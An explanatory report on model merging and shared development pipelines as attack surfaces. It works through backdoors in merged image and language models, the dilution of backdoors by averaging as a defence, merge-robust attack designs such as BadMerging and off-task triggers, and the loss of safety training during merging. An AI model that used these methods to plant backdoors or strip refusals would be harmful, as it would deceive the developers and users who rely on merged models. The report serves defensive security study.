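# Model merging and shared development environments as attack surfaces

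## How several parties build one model, and where tampering can enter

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. A mid-sized language model has several billion weights. Training sets them by small adjustments over a very large body of data. Few organisations can pay to do this from scratch, so most developers start with a base model that someone else has pre-trained and train it further on a smaller set of examples for one job, such as working in Japanese or handling insurance claims. This further training is called fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

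Developers exchange checkpoints through model hubs, public sites where account holders store and share models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. Developers also merge models, using arithmetic to combine the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base model into one model, usually with no further training. A released model may therefore contain the work of a dozen contributors who have never met, and it will have passed through the software they used to train, convert and load it. Anyone who supplies one of these models or tools can tamper with it. The merging party, the person or organisation that combines the models, mostly sees files of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them.

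### Merging as arithmetic

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made: the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, number by number. Merging methods scale these task vectors and add them back onto the base model. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, a study of attacks on merged language models, give the general form:

merged model = base model + sum of (coefficient × task vector)

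The merge uses one task vector and one merging coefficient per contributor. The merging party chooses the coefficients, and the contributors usually never learn them.

Take a toy model with only two weights. Three contributors fine-tune it, each for a different job, and send in their checkpoints.

| | First weight | Second weight | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| Contributor A | 1.6 | 2.0 | (+0.6, 0) |
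| Contributor B | 1.3 | 2.9 | (+0.3, +0.9) |
| Contributor C | 0.7 | 2.6 | (−0.3, +0.6) |

With a coefficient of 1/3 for everyone, the first weight becomes 1.0 + (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3)/3 = 1.2, and the second becomes 2.0 + (0 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 2.5. If the merging party thinks less of C's work and sets the coefficients at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the merged weights become 1.42 and 2.51, and C's share of the change shrinks from (−0.1, +0.2) to (−0.03, +0.06). C doesn't control the coefficients, but the formula doesn't check what C sent. Good or bad, it goes into the final weights at whatever scale the merging party picked, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe contributors as having "direct write access" to the model.

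Simple averaging, the simplest method, sets every coefficient to one divided by the number of contributors, which gives the same result as averaging the checkpoints themselves. Task arithmetic uses one fixed coefficient for everybody, however many contributors there are. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attack study on image classifiers by several of the same researchers, gives this coefficient as 0.3. It reports that task arithmetic does well on models from different domains, while averaging suits models from the same domain. The two methods barely differ with three contributors, but with ten, averaging keeps a tenth of each contributor's original change and task arithmetic keeps three tenths.

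TIES handles interference, which occurs when contributors change the same weight in different directions. It first sets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the upward or downward changes have the larger total, and combines only the changes in that direction. For the first weight of the toy model, the upward changes (+0.6 and +0.3) total more than C's downward change (−0.3), so TIES drops C's change.

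DARE instead deletes a random share of the entries in each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps 80 percent of the entries, it divides each remaining one by 0.8. Contributor A's +0.6 then has an 80 percent chance of becoming +0.75 and a 20 percent chance of becoming zero, so its expected value is still +0.6. DARE only prepares the task vectors. The merging party then combines them by averaging, TIES or another rule.

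*Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) compared three ways of merging the same set of fine-tuned parts at ordinary settings: TIES (keeping 30 percent of entries), DARE (keeping 80 percent) and plain averaging. TIES did slightly better than DARE, and accuracy fell under all three as more parts were merged. A merging party therefore has a reason to use few parts, and under plain averaging each part then has more influence on the merged model.

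Some newer methods compute the coefficients from data. RegMean derives them layer by layer from the models' internal activations. AdaMerging also gives each layer its own coefficient, but tunes them on unlabelled examples to make the merged model's predictions as confident as possible. This variety complicates an attack, because an attacker who submits one task vector has to guess how the other party will merge it.

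All of the methods require models that share an architecture and a base model. *Model Merging* (2026) explains this requirement in terms of a shared basin, a region of weight settings within which one can move from one good model to another without passing through bad ones. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay in the same basin, unlike unrelated models. For that reason, the 27 Hugging Face models in its experiments all descend from Mistral-7B.

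Finding parts that share a base is difficult. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 fine-tuning add-ons at random from public listings, 40 for each of two base-model families, and checked whether each would work on the base model specified for the audit. Six passed. Of those that loaded, 66 percent belonged to a different base model and another 18 percent contained numbers so close to zero that they changed almost nothing. An add-on that failed because it was made for another version of a model, such as version 0.2, would still work for people who use that version. None of these results points to malice, but they do show that a merging party has to verify for itself even which model a part belongs to.

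### Adapters

The add-ons in that audit were adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model and can be shared separately. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only the extra weights and keeps the base model's weights frozen.

A language model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds 16,777,216 numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every one of them, so its task vector for that matrix is just as large. LoRA saves space by writing the change as the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 × 16 and one of 16 × 4,096. The number 16 is the rank, which the person training the adapter chooses. Together, the thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many as the full matrix. At two bytes per number, they take up a quarter of a megabyte instead of 32 megabytes.

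Multiplying the two thin matrices again gives a 4,096 × 4,096 table of changes, so an adapter is a task vector in compressed form. A merging party can add it to the base model permanently, combine it with other adapters by any of the methods above, or keep it as a separate file and load it only when needed. The low rank limits how varied the change can be, but the quarter-megabyte file can still alter all 16.8 million entries in the matrix.

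### Changed behaviour and malicious code

The most studied attack on model merging is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a patch in an image. In *RogueMerge*'s example, the model produces the output the attacker wants when the prompt contains the keyword "Magic", and answers normally otherwise. *BadMerging* uses an image patch that covers part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker replaces the picture *x* with *δ·m + (1 − m)·x*, multiplying pixel by pixel, where *δ* is the patch's pattern and the mask *m* is one where the patch goes and zero elsewhere.

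Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs, without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. For example, a traffic sign classifier might have a backdoor that makes it label any sign bearing a certain sticker as a stop sign. If it correctly names 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, its clean accuracy is 95 percent. If the sticker is then added to 1,000 photographs of other signs and the classifier labels 920 of them as stop signs, its attack success rate is 92 percent. The attacker wants both numbers to be high, but a merging party that does not know about the sticker can measure only clean accuracy.

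*Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, the online AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), distinguishes backdoors from sabotage. Sabotage spoils the model's answers to regular inputs, and ordinary tests find it fairly easily. A backdoor leaves those answers alone and responds only to a secret trigger, and OWASP points out that a model contains no code for a reviewer to read. In a third kind of attack, which falls between the two, an attacker makes a model generally weaker against known tricks. For instance, the model may become more willing to comply with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) or to reveal its operator's confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues test both in *RogueMerge*. These changes need no secret trigger, so a defender who tries the same tricks before release has a fair chance of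 noticing them.

In all these cases, the harm comes from what the model does once people use it. Tampering can also run malicious code on a developer's machine. Some model file formats can carry program instructions as well as numbers, and those instructions run when somebody loads the file. Poisoned software packages, a more familiar threat, can do the same when somebody installs them. Both attacks harm the developer first, before anyone has merged or released anything. Coefficients, clean accuracy and attack success rates are irrelevant to this kind of harm.

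The two harms need different checks. A scan for hidden instructions will pass a file that contains only numbers, even if someone has backdoored them, and a behavioural test of the model comes too late if loading it has already leaked the server's passwords. An attacker who causes the second harm can also cause the first, because code running on a machine where a team keeps its weights can rewrite them.

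### One team, from download to release

This example shows where each of these possibilities arises. A hypothetical company with four engineers wants a model that answers questions in Dutch about insurance claims.

The engineers begin by setting up a shared server and installing a training library, a merging tool and the several dozen smaller packages they depend on. This software is the first place tampering can enter. OWASP notes that in AI projects much of the outside software runs during development rather than in the finished product, and that a malicious component can then reach the training data and the model's parameters directly. The same server holds the company's most sensitive material, real claims records, because a model cannot learn claims handling from made-up ones.

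Next they go to a hub and download a base model, a checkpoint that someone has fine-tuned for Dutch, and an adapter for insurance law from a user who reports excellent scores in the model card. This step opens two entry points. The files may run code when a program loads them, and the weights may carry a backdoor even if the files are safe to load. The engineers picked the adapter for its scores, which is the normal way to choose. *RogueMerge* cites a real Japanese mathematics model whose developers merged community models chosen for their language and reasoning skills. An attacker who knows this can publish something useful for a popular task and wait for others to merge it.

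The Dutch checkpoint is in an older file format, so one engineer sends it to a conversion service, a hosted program that rewrites a model from one format into another. The team has no practical way to compare the returned file with the original. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* refers to the security firm HiddenLayer's published attack on such a service.

Two partner insurers have claims records that would improve the model, but they are not allowed to share them. The three companies therefore train together by federated learning. A central server sends the current model to each company, which trains it on its own records and returns the updated version. The server combines these versions into a new model and sends it out for the next round. This step resembles a merge, but it is repeated every round. A dishonest partner can see the result of each round and adjust its next contribution,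 which someone who uploads an adapter only once cannot do.

Finally, the team merges its parts, tests the merged model on a few hundred ordinary claims questions, and publishes it on the hub under the company's account. All four engineers hold access tokens that let them overwrite the published files, so anyone who steals one token can replace the model after it has passed its tests.

| Entry point | What an attacker must control | First harm |
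|---|---|---|
| Contributed weights | One checkpoint or adapter that the team decides to merge | Changed behaviour |
| Training updates | One participant in the joint training, or that participant's data | Changed behaviour |
| Model files | One file that the team loads, in a format that can carry code | Code on the developer's machine |
| Hub services | The service, or the credentials it uses to read and rewrite models | Either |
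| Packages | One package anywhere in the chain of dependencies, or a name that the team installs by mistake | Code on the developer's machine |
| Accounts | One password or access token with permission to change files | Either |

Stealing a token requires a break-in or a successful deception, but the attacker can then replace the real model with any other. Contributing weights requires no break-in, since the attacker uses the hub as everyone else does, but the attacker is less certain of the result. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues assume that only one of the merged models comes from the attacker, who may be a stranger publishing on an open platform or one of several companies in a joint project. *RogueMerge* assumes that the attacker does not know the merging algorithm, its settings, or the number and identity of the other contributors. Experiments are needed to determine whether an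 attack can succeed under such conditions, and the outcome depends heavily on the coefficients.

### How OWASP describes the risk

*LLM03:2025* is the third entry in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models. It treats merging as part of the supply chain, the outside suppliers a product depends on. OWASP's main complaint is that published models come with no strong assurance of where they came from. A model card, the description that accompanies a model on a hub, provides information but no guarantees. An attacker can take over a supplier's account or open one with a similar name. Collaborative merging and conversion services in shared environments give attackers more ways in, and OWASP says that an attacker can use merging to get around reviews. The entry also mentions serving software that downloads adapters and applies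 them to a running model, so a bad adapter may arrive without any merge.

Some of the scenarios in the entry describe real incidents, while others are plausible but have no named case. In the PoisonGPT incident, people edited a model's parameters directly so that it would spread false information, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Attackers also used a public package registry to get a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, onto developers' machines. The scenario closest to this report's subject is one of those without a named case. In it, a compromised supplier provides a bad LoRA adapter and somebody merges it into a language model on Hugging Face.

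The entry also doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of harm. In one scenario, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter to include "hidden vulnerabilities and malicious code", which then activates while the model runs and manipulates its outputs. An adapter in a numbers-only format contains no code, but its weights can still manipulate outputs. A team that took the wording literally might assume such an adapter was safe because a malware scan found nothing.

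The AI Exchange sorts attacks more carefully, by where they happen. Data poisoning means tampering with the material from which a model learns. Development-environment poisoning means tampering with the parameters, code or configuration inside the organisation that builds the model. Supply-chain poisoning means manipulating a model before the victim obtains it. For the Dutch company, these would be a doctored claims record, an intruder editing weights on the shared server, and an insurance-law adapter that was tampered with before the company obtained it. OWASP points out that parameters need protecting while somebody might alter them, and in the supply-chain case that moment has passed by the time the recipient has the model.

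The guide lists federated learning, adapter merging and conversion services as cases where development crosses trust boundaries, meaning that material passes from people under one organisation's control to people under another's. According to the guide, collaboration can improve security, because one theft cannot expose all the training data if it stays spread over several organisations. But collaboration also enlarges the attack surface and, in particular, increases the threat of data poisoning. The partner insurers do not fit neatly into any of the three categories, because they belong to the project but the company cannot see what happens on their machines.

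OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the top ten on August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the project, says the supply chain entry now explicitly covers third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts, which attackers may poison, tamper with or replace. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a company that sells security training, also lists conversion pipelines and serving frameworks. Neither account mentions merging by name, though the 2025 entry does.

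Supply chain has moved from third place to fourth in the new ranking, but this is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. According to HackerDNA, the ranking is based 75 percent on a community vote and 25 percent on data on past incidents, and supply chain fell because another entry, on AI agents with too many permissions, rose from sixth place to third.

It is hard to establish how many models in circulation are merges. OWASP called merging very popular on Hugging Face in the 2025 entry and pointed to merged models at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by test scores. *RogueMerge* also cites the leaderboard and adds that companies have begun to offer merging as a service. But merged models could top the leaderboard even if there were few of them, and neither source gives a count.

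*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face models and their downloads, provides the nearest measurement. It found that 7 percent of downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. That figure covers further pre-training, fine-tuning and adapters, so it does not measure the share of merged models. Because it counts only downloads, it also leaves out merged models that companies build from public parts and run on their own servers.

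## What averaging weakens and what it passes on

A backdoor that works almost every time in one model often stops working when someone merges that model with others. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues used existing attacks to backdoor image classifiers, then merged them with clean ones. The attacks' success rates fell from near 100 percent to below 20 percent. This happened without any attempt to find or remove the backdoors, because merging scales down each model's contribution.

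### Dilution in one number

Suppose a model gives each input a single score and produces the attacker's output whenever the score is above 0. An input with the trigger scores −1 in the base model, so the model responds normally. The attacker's task vector adds 3, which raises the score to +2 in the attacker's checkpoint and makes the backdoor fire. The other contributors don't know about the trigger, and in this example their task vectors don't change the score. After a merge with coefficient *c*, the score is therefore −1 + 3*c*.

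| Coefficient | Where it might arise | Score with trigger | Backdoor fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's checkpoint by itself | +2.0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Average of two models | +0.5 | Yes |
| 1/3 | Average of three models | 0 | No |
| 0.3 | Task arithmetic | −0.1 | No |
| 0.2 | Average of five models | −0.4 | No |

The score crosses zero at a coefficient of one third. Below that, the merged weights still contain part of the attacker's change, but the trigger no longer raises the score above zero.

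Useful skills keep their full strength under the same scaling, at least when the contributors trained for the same job. If ten contributors each raise the score of a correct answer by 3, averaging gives 10 × 0.1 × 3 = 3. The backdoor comes from only one contributor, so it keeps only 0.3. Contributors with different jobs reinforce each other much less. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between task vectors from different tasks, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated. In such a merge, the useful skills shrink along with the backdoor, so the merging party has a reason to choose larger coefficients.

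Real models have no single score, but Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted their classifiers' internal features for triggered pictures. At a coefficient of 1, these features formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the coefficient fell, each picture's features moved gradually out of the cluster, and near 0 they were scattered according to what the pictures actually showed. Different pictures leave the attacker's class at different coefficients, so a real attack success rate can fall gradually, whereas the toy backdoor switches off all at once.

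### Averaging as a defence

If merging weakens backdoors by accident, a defender might also do it on purpose. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested this on models that classify text. Most of their experiments used BERT-Base, a small language model, and five known attacks:

- BadNet inserts rare letter strings into the text.
- InsertSent adds a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rewrites the text in an unusual sentence structure.
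- LWS replaces words with synonyms.
- BITE works in several words that the training data already associates with the attacker's label.

In the main experiments, the attacker tampered with 20 percent of the training examples. The researchers then averaged six checkpoints for the same task, giving each a coefficient of one sixth. One checkpoint was clean, and the other five were each backdoored with a different attack. The table gives the mean attack success rate over the five attacks, in percent.

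| Dataset | Backdoored model | After averaging | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| QNLI (questions and possible answers) | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

The last column shows the attack success rate for a clean model, which can be above zero even though the model has no backdoor. On OLID, the attacker wants offensive posts to pass as harmless. A clean model mislabels some of them as harmless, particularly after an attack has reworded them, and each mistake counts as a success for the attacker. Arora and colleagues treat the clean model's rate as an approximate lower bound for any defence of this kind.

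Against that baseline, averaging looks much less like a failure on OLID. It left the attack success rate at 50.5 percent, but a model with no backdoor would have reached 42.4 percent, so the excess is 8.1 points. The excess is 4.7 points on SST-2 and 11.1 points on QNLI, the largest of the four, even though the rates after averaging seem close on those two. These differences are rough because a backdoor and an ordinary mistake can affect the same text. The averaged classifier also still misses half of the altered OLID posts, and replacing it with a clean BERT model would not help a moderator much.

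The defence barely changed clean accuracy, which rose from 92.4 to 92.9 percent on SST-2 and fell from 89.5 to 88.9 on QNLI. The merging method made little difference. On SST-2, the mean attack success rate fell to 22.8 percent with TIES and 23.5 with Fisher merging, which gives more weight to parameters estimated to be important. DAN, a rival defence that tries to filter out triggered inputs without changing the model, did better on OLID (27.2 percent) and QNLI (3.2 percent), but it requires knowing in advance how many inputs contain a trigger.

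Attacks succeeded far less often when more models were averaged. When Arora and colleagues averaged one backdoored SST-2 model with one clean model, between 34.7 and 66.1 percent of attacks still succeeded, depending on the attack. BadNet's success rate fell from 59.3 percent with two models to 12.7 percent with six. A defender who knows that one model is clean should use it alone, so averaging is more useful when no model is known to be clean. The researchers partly address this case by averaging the five backdoored models without a clean one. BadNet then succeeded 17.3 percent of the time and InsertSent 4.0 percent, so a defender can get most of the benefit even if every model is compromised, provided that their triggers differ.

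The attack's success also depends on which clean model is averaged in, not only on the coefficient. Arora and colleagues averaged the backdoored SST-2 models with clean models trained on reviews from other sites. With a coefficient of one half, InsertSent succeeded 99.4 percent of the time when the clean model was trained on IMDB reviews, but 23.9 percent of the time when it was trained on Amazon reviews. This is probably because the other models also move the triggered score, some further than others, which the toy example leaves out. Merging the backdoored model with the IMDB model, the Amazon model and a third trained on Yelp reviews reduced InsertSent's success rate to 5.1 percent.

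Training time also mattered. When a model backdoored over nine passes through the data was averaged with a clean model trained for three, the attack still succeeded 67.3 percent of the time, far more often than with the other combinations. Longer training probably changed the weights more. If the attacker's task vector in the toy example added 6 to the score, the backdoor would fire at any coefficient above one sixth.

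Larger models gave similar results. On SST-2, averaging reduced BadNet's success rate to 7.0 percent in Llama2-7B and 5.0 percent in Mistral-7B, both fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers also averaged a clean model with backdoored text generators from a public backdoor-detection competition. This cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's text from 98.5 to 2.0 percent. But on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the merged model scored 55.5, compared with 50.0 for the backdoored model and 61.8 for the clean one. The clean model did better on both measures, so the objection holds here.

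The method also requires several models that do the same job. This is realistic for sentiment classifiers, since the researchers found eight on Hugging Face, though they knew little about how these were trained. Merging a backdoored model with random pairs of them reduced attack success considerably. But the Dutch insurance company is unlikely to find six models for claims handling in Dutch.

### A backdoor as a difference of weights

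An attacker's task vector mixes two things, the skill that makes the model worth merging and the backdoor. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, separate them by training the same model twice, once with the backdoor and once without. The backdoor vector is the difference:

backdoor vector = backdoored fine-tuned weights − clean fine-tuned weights

Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.6 after clean fine-tuning and 1.9 after fine-tuning with a backdoor. The attacker's task vector for that weight is +0.9, of which +0.6 is the skill and +0.3 the backdoor. A merge with a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.06 for the skill and 0.03 for the backdoor. The merging party can't separate the two, because it receives only the final value, 1.9.

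Pawlak and colleagues tested the arithmetic on image classifiers, using a trigger patch that covered 1 percent of the picture. When they added a backdoor vector to a clean model and gradually increased the vector's scale, attack success rose steeply while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same. Subtracting a backdoor vector weakened an attack, and they based a defence on this.

They also found that one backdoor can strengthen another. Adding the vector from a second attack raised the success rate of the first, an effect they call positive transfer. The effect was strong when the attacks differed only in the random seed or the patch's position, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks. For some pairs of attacks, it ran mostly in one direction. For example, adding the vector for BadNets, an old attack with a fixed patch, strengthened the attack from *BadMerging*,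 but not the reverse.

This result qualifies the finding in *Here's a Free Lunch* that five backdoors in one merge mostly diluted each other. The similarity of the vectors helps explain the result. Clean task vectors for the same image task had cosine similarities between 0.54 and 0.56. Backdoor vectors were less alike for BadNets, at 0.39 to 0.47, and more alike for *BadMerging*, at 0.60 to 0.72. Averaging preserves what the contributions have in common, which can include parts of two backdoors made by attackers working independently.

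Merging can dilute an ordinary backdoor almost completely. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task, at a coefficient of 0.1. BadNets, an ordinary backdoor attack, then succeeded on 0.2 percent of triggered pictures in CIFAR100 and 0.26 percent in ImageNet100, two sets of everyday pictures sorted into 100 classes. The attack from *BadMerging*, designed to survive merging, succeeded on 27.3 and 84.0 percent. BadNets succeeded more often when the researchers combined several of its backdoor vectors into one before the merge, reaching 12.2 and 29.5 percent among ten models and 100 percent on both datasets among six.

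Arora and colleagues' figures still hold for the attacks they tested, since Pawlak and colleagues worked only with image classifiers and did not repeat the text experiments. But the figures apply only to attackers who built a backdoor for one model without knowing that anyone would merge it.

Some weaknesses reach the merged model without any malicious contributor. The merging formula includes the base model without a scaling coefficient, so averaging can't dilute a flaw that was there before fine-tuning. Pawlak and colleagues searched for patterns that already fool the base model, and these still worked on merges of only clean models. Adding more models for the same task weakened the effect, but adding models for different tasks did not. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, attacks using this kind of pattern succeeded only when one contributed model also had a matching backdoor.

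### Losing safety training without an attacker

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, changes the weights, and merging can dilute that change like any other. Using the same numbers as in the toy example, suppose the input is a harmful request and the model refuses when the score is above 0. The base model scores −1 and complies. Safety training adds 3, so the trained model refuses. If only one contributor has had this training and that contributor's coefficient is one third or lower, the merged model complies again, even though nobody intended it.

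*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli et al., 2024) evaluated several popular methods for merging language models and found that they pass on a contributing model's poor safety behaviour along with its expertise. Later studies show that the result depends on which models have had safety training.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) comes closest to the toy example. It merges each of two instruction-tuned language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model, increasing the base model's share in steps. As that share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell and then levelled off near the base models' own scores of roughly 43 to 60 percent. Scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for causing serious harm, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 percent.

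The paper concludes that the base model is a "Safety Floor". Anyone can already download it, so merging it with its safer descendant creates no new risk for the public. This argument is reasonable for people who want a harmful model. It is of little use to a company that merges a safety-trained model into its product and expects the refusals to survive, because the company's customers would never have used the base model.

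*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models. Almost none of the harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, succeeded against the merged models. The five models came from base models that already had safety training, so the refusals were in the part of the formula that merging does not scale down. The requests also used no jailbreaks, and a model can pass that test even if it has lost some of its resistance to cleverer prompts.

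Starting from a safe model may not be enough, because, as *SafeMERGE* notes, fine-tuning can erode safety training even when the examples are harmless. If several contributors' models lose refusals in the same way, their task vectors share that change, and averaging preserves it just as it preserves a shared skill. *SafeMERGE* therefore compares the layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-trained one and merges in the safe version only where the two have diverged.

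Other work uses merging to restore safety. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between the task vector of a specialist model and that of a safety-trained one, and report that the resulting specialists are safer and remain useful. Subtracting the safety vector from a safety-trained model can instead recover a version without the safeguards, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

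Partial losses may be hard to see in ordinary tests. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small set of answers from models merged by ordinary methods. Toxicity classifiers scored the answers as acceptable, even though the models' measured internal states had drifted from those of the safety-trained model. Such drift is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the model will do harm. The merged model also needs its own tests, because an attacker can exploit a process that tests only the contributing models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful response rates of up to 85.4 percent after merging models that had behaved safely on their own.

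### When averaging protects

Averaging protects against a backdoor when the contributors are independent, the coefficients are small and the attacker has not planned for a merge. Of these conditions, the merging party controls only the coefficients, and it must trade off safety against quality when setting them.

Independence is difficult to check on a public hub. Suppose a team averages five models with a coefficient of 0.2 each. One copy of the toy backdoor leaves the score at −0.4. If two models carry the same backdoor, the score becomes −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = +0.2, and the backdoor fires. An attacker could arrange this with two accounts. It could also happen without the developers' knowledge, if two of them fine-tuned the same poisoned checkpoint and published the results under different names. Arora and colleagues gave each of their backdoored models a different trigger, so their results do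 not cover this case.

Coefficients are small only when a merge combines many parts or someone chooses to use little of each. If the Dutch insurance company averages its language checkpoint and its legal adapter, each has a coefficient of one half, and the toy backdoor fires. If the company instead loads the adapter as a separate file while the model runs, the adapter's full change normally applies, so averaging offers no protection. Adding more parts would dilute a backdoor further, but the company would give up accuracy to guard against an attack that may not exist.

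The company can't control whether the attacker has planned for a merge. The older attacks tested in *BadMerging* failed because their designers had assumed that victims would use the backdoored model without merging it. Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor to work across the whole range of merging coefficients, and it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with only one malicious model in the merge.

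## Backdoors that survive merging

An attacker who contributes one model to a merge doesn't control the merging coefficients, so the backdoor has to work at whatever values the merging party picks. Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging, the attack their paper is named after, to meet this requirement. In their main experiments, they merged six image classifiers, each for a different task, and only one came from the attacker. When the attacker's model was for CIFAR100, the attack succeeded on 96.7 to 99.5 percent of images containing the trigger, depending on which of five merging methods they used.

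Older attacks did far worse on the same merges. The paper's introduction puts them all below 20 percent, but the strongest, Dynamic Backdoor, reached 28.3 percent under AdaMerging. BadNets never got above 5 percent.

### A trigger that works at both ends

In the previous section's toy example, an input with the trigger scored −1 in the base model and +2 in the attacker's checkpoint, so the backdoor stopped firing once merging pulled the score below zero. Suppose the attacker instead finds a trigger that the base model already misclassifies, with a score of +0.5, and contributes a model that raises the score to +2. After a merge with coefficient *c*, the score is 0.5 + 1.5*c*. This is above zero for every coefficient from 0 to 1, so the attacker no longer needs to know which one the merging party chose.

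Real classifiers behave in roughly this way. As the coefficient changes, a triggered picture's features move gradually, which Zhang and colleagues call an interpolation property. If the model puts the picture in the attacker's class at coefficients of 0 and 1, it usually does the same at the values in between, though not always, because the boundary around a class can curve. They found pictures that the model put in the attacker's class at 0 and 1 but not at 0.3, so they also strengthened the attack at the values in between. This helped most with larger classifiers.

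They also tested each half of the attack separately, on CIFAR100 with task arithmetic:

| What the attacker uses | Attack success rate after merging |
|---|---|
| A patch that fools the base model, with a clean contribution | 18.2% |
| A backdoored contribution, with an ordinary patch | 21.8% |
| Both together | 98.1% |

The first row may seem puzzling, because the same kind of patch succeeded 96.4 percent of the time against a merge of only the five clean models. But none of those five was trained on CIFAR100. The patch almost never worked on a clean CIFAR100 model, so adding one to the merge probably made the merged model less susceptible. The merge lacks this protection when the attacker supplies the CIFAR100 model.

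Keeping the details of the merge secret gives little protection. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker see the other contributors' changes, the attack's success rate rose only from 98.1 to 100 percent. Adding contributors gave slightly more protection, lowering the success rate from 100 percent with two models to 92.5 percent with eight. Because task arithmetic uses a fixed coefficient, this decline must come from interference between contributors.

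Merging many models for the same job is a harder test for a backdoor, because averaging shrinks the coefficient. Zhang and colleagues still report success rates above 90 percent. Pawlak and colleagues found lower rates when they merged ten such models, especially on CIFAR100. The two teams' set-ups differed, but the CIFAR100 result suggests that averaging enough models can weaken even a backdoor built to survive merging.

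The attack does not show up in ordinary tests. Under task arithmetic, the merged model averaged 76.5 percent accuracy over its six tasks without the attack and 76.4 percent with it.

### Attacking someone else's job

In the experiments so far, the attacker corrupts the task that the contributed model is supposed to perform. For example, the attacker contributes a backdoored CIFAR100 model, and the merged model then labels any CIFAR100 image with the trigger patch "aquarium fish". Zhang and colleagues call this an on-task attack. In an off-task attack, the attacker targets a task that another contributor added to the merge.

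In one example, the attacker again supplies a CIFAR100 model, which has nothing to do with traffic, and an honest contributor supplies a clean model that classifies traffic signs. The merged model labels a 120 km/h speed limit sign as a stop sign if the sign carries the attacker's patch.

This is possible because all of the classifiers descend from CLIP-like models, which match pictures with written descriptions. They classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes and picking the closest. Contributors normally fine-tune only the half of the model that handles pictures, because changing the language half takes more computation and brings no benefit. Every contributor's model therefore represents the words "stop sign" with the same numbers. An attacker who knows the name of the class and has a few pictures of it can design a backdoor to target those numbers without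 knowing what other signs the merged model will have to recognise.

With "stop sign" as the target, the attack's success rate ranged from 92.9 percent under RegMean to 99.1 percent under task arithmetic. The researchers also tested four targets from datasets of cars, indoor and outdoor scenes, satellite images and pets. The lowest success rate was 89.2 percent, for a car model that resembled many others in its dataset.

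So a contribution's advertised purpose doesn't limit the damage it can do. The merging party is unlikely to test a model built for everyday pictures on road signs. One contribution can also carry several backdoors, some on-task and some off-task. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of backdoors from five to fifteen, their average success rate fell only from 98.8 to 96.5 percent.

### Contributors who train only adapters

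BadMerging assumes that the attacker can fine-tune every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing power if the model is large. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines an attacker who can train only a LoRA adapter. Its experiments used a larger image model, ViT-L/14, and merged one malicious model with five benign ones. BadMerging's on-task success rate dropped from 98.6 percent with full fine-tuning to between 46.8 and 58.6 percent with LoRA, depending on the adapter's rank. Its off-task success rate dropped from 98.3 percent to between 30.4 and 41.9 percent.

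The backdoor probably survived poorly with LoRA because LoRA changes the weights much less. Full fine-tuning moved the attacker's weights a straight-line distance of 129 units from the base model's in the on-task case, while LoRA moved them between 4 and 8 units. Merging scaled that small change down further, leaving little of the backdoor.

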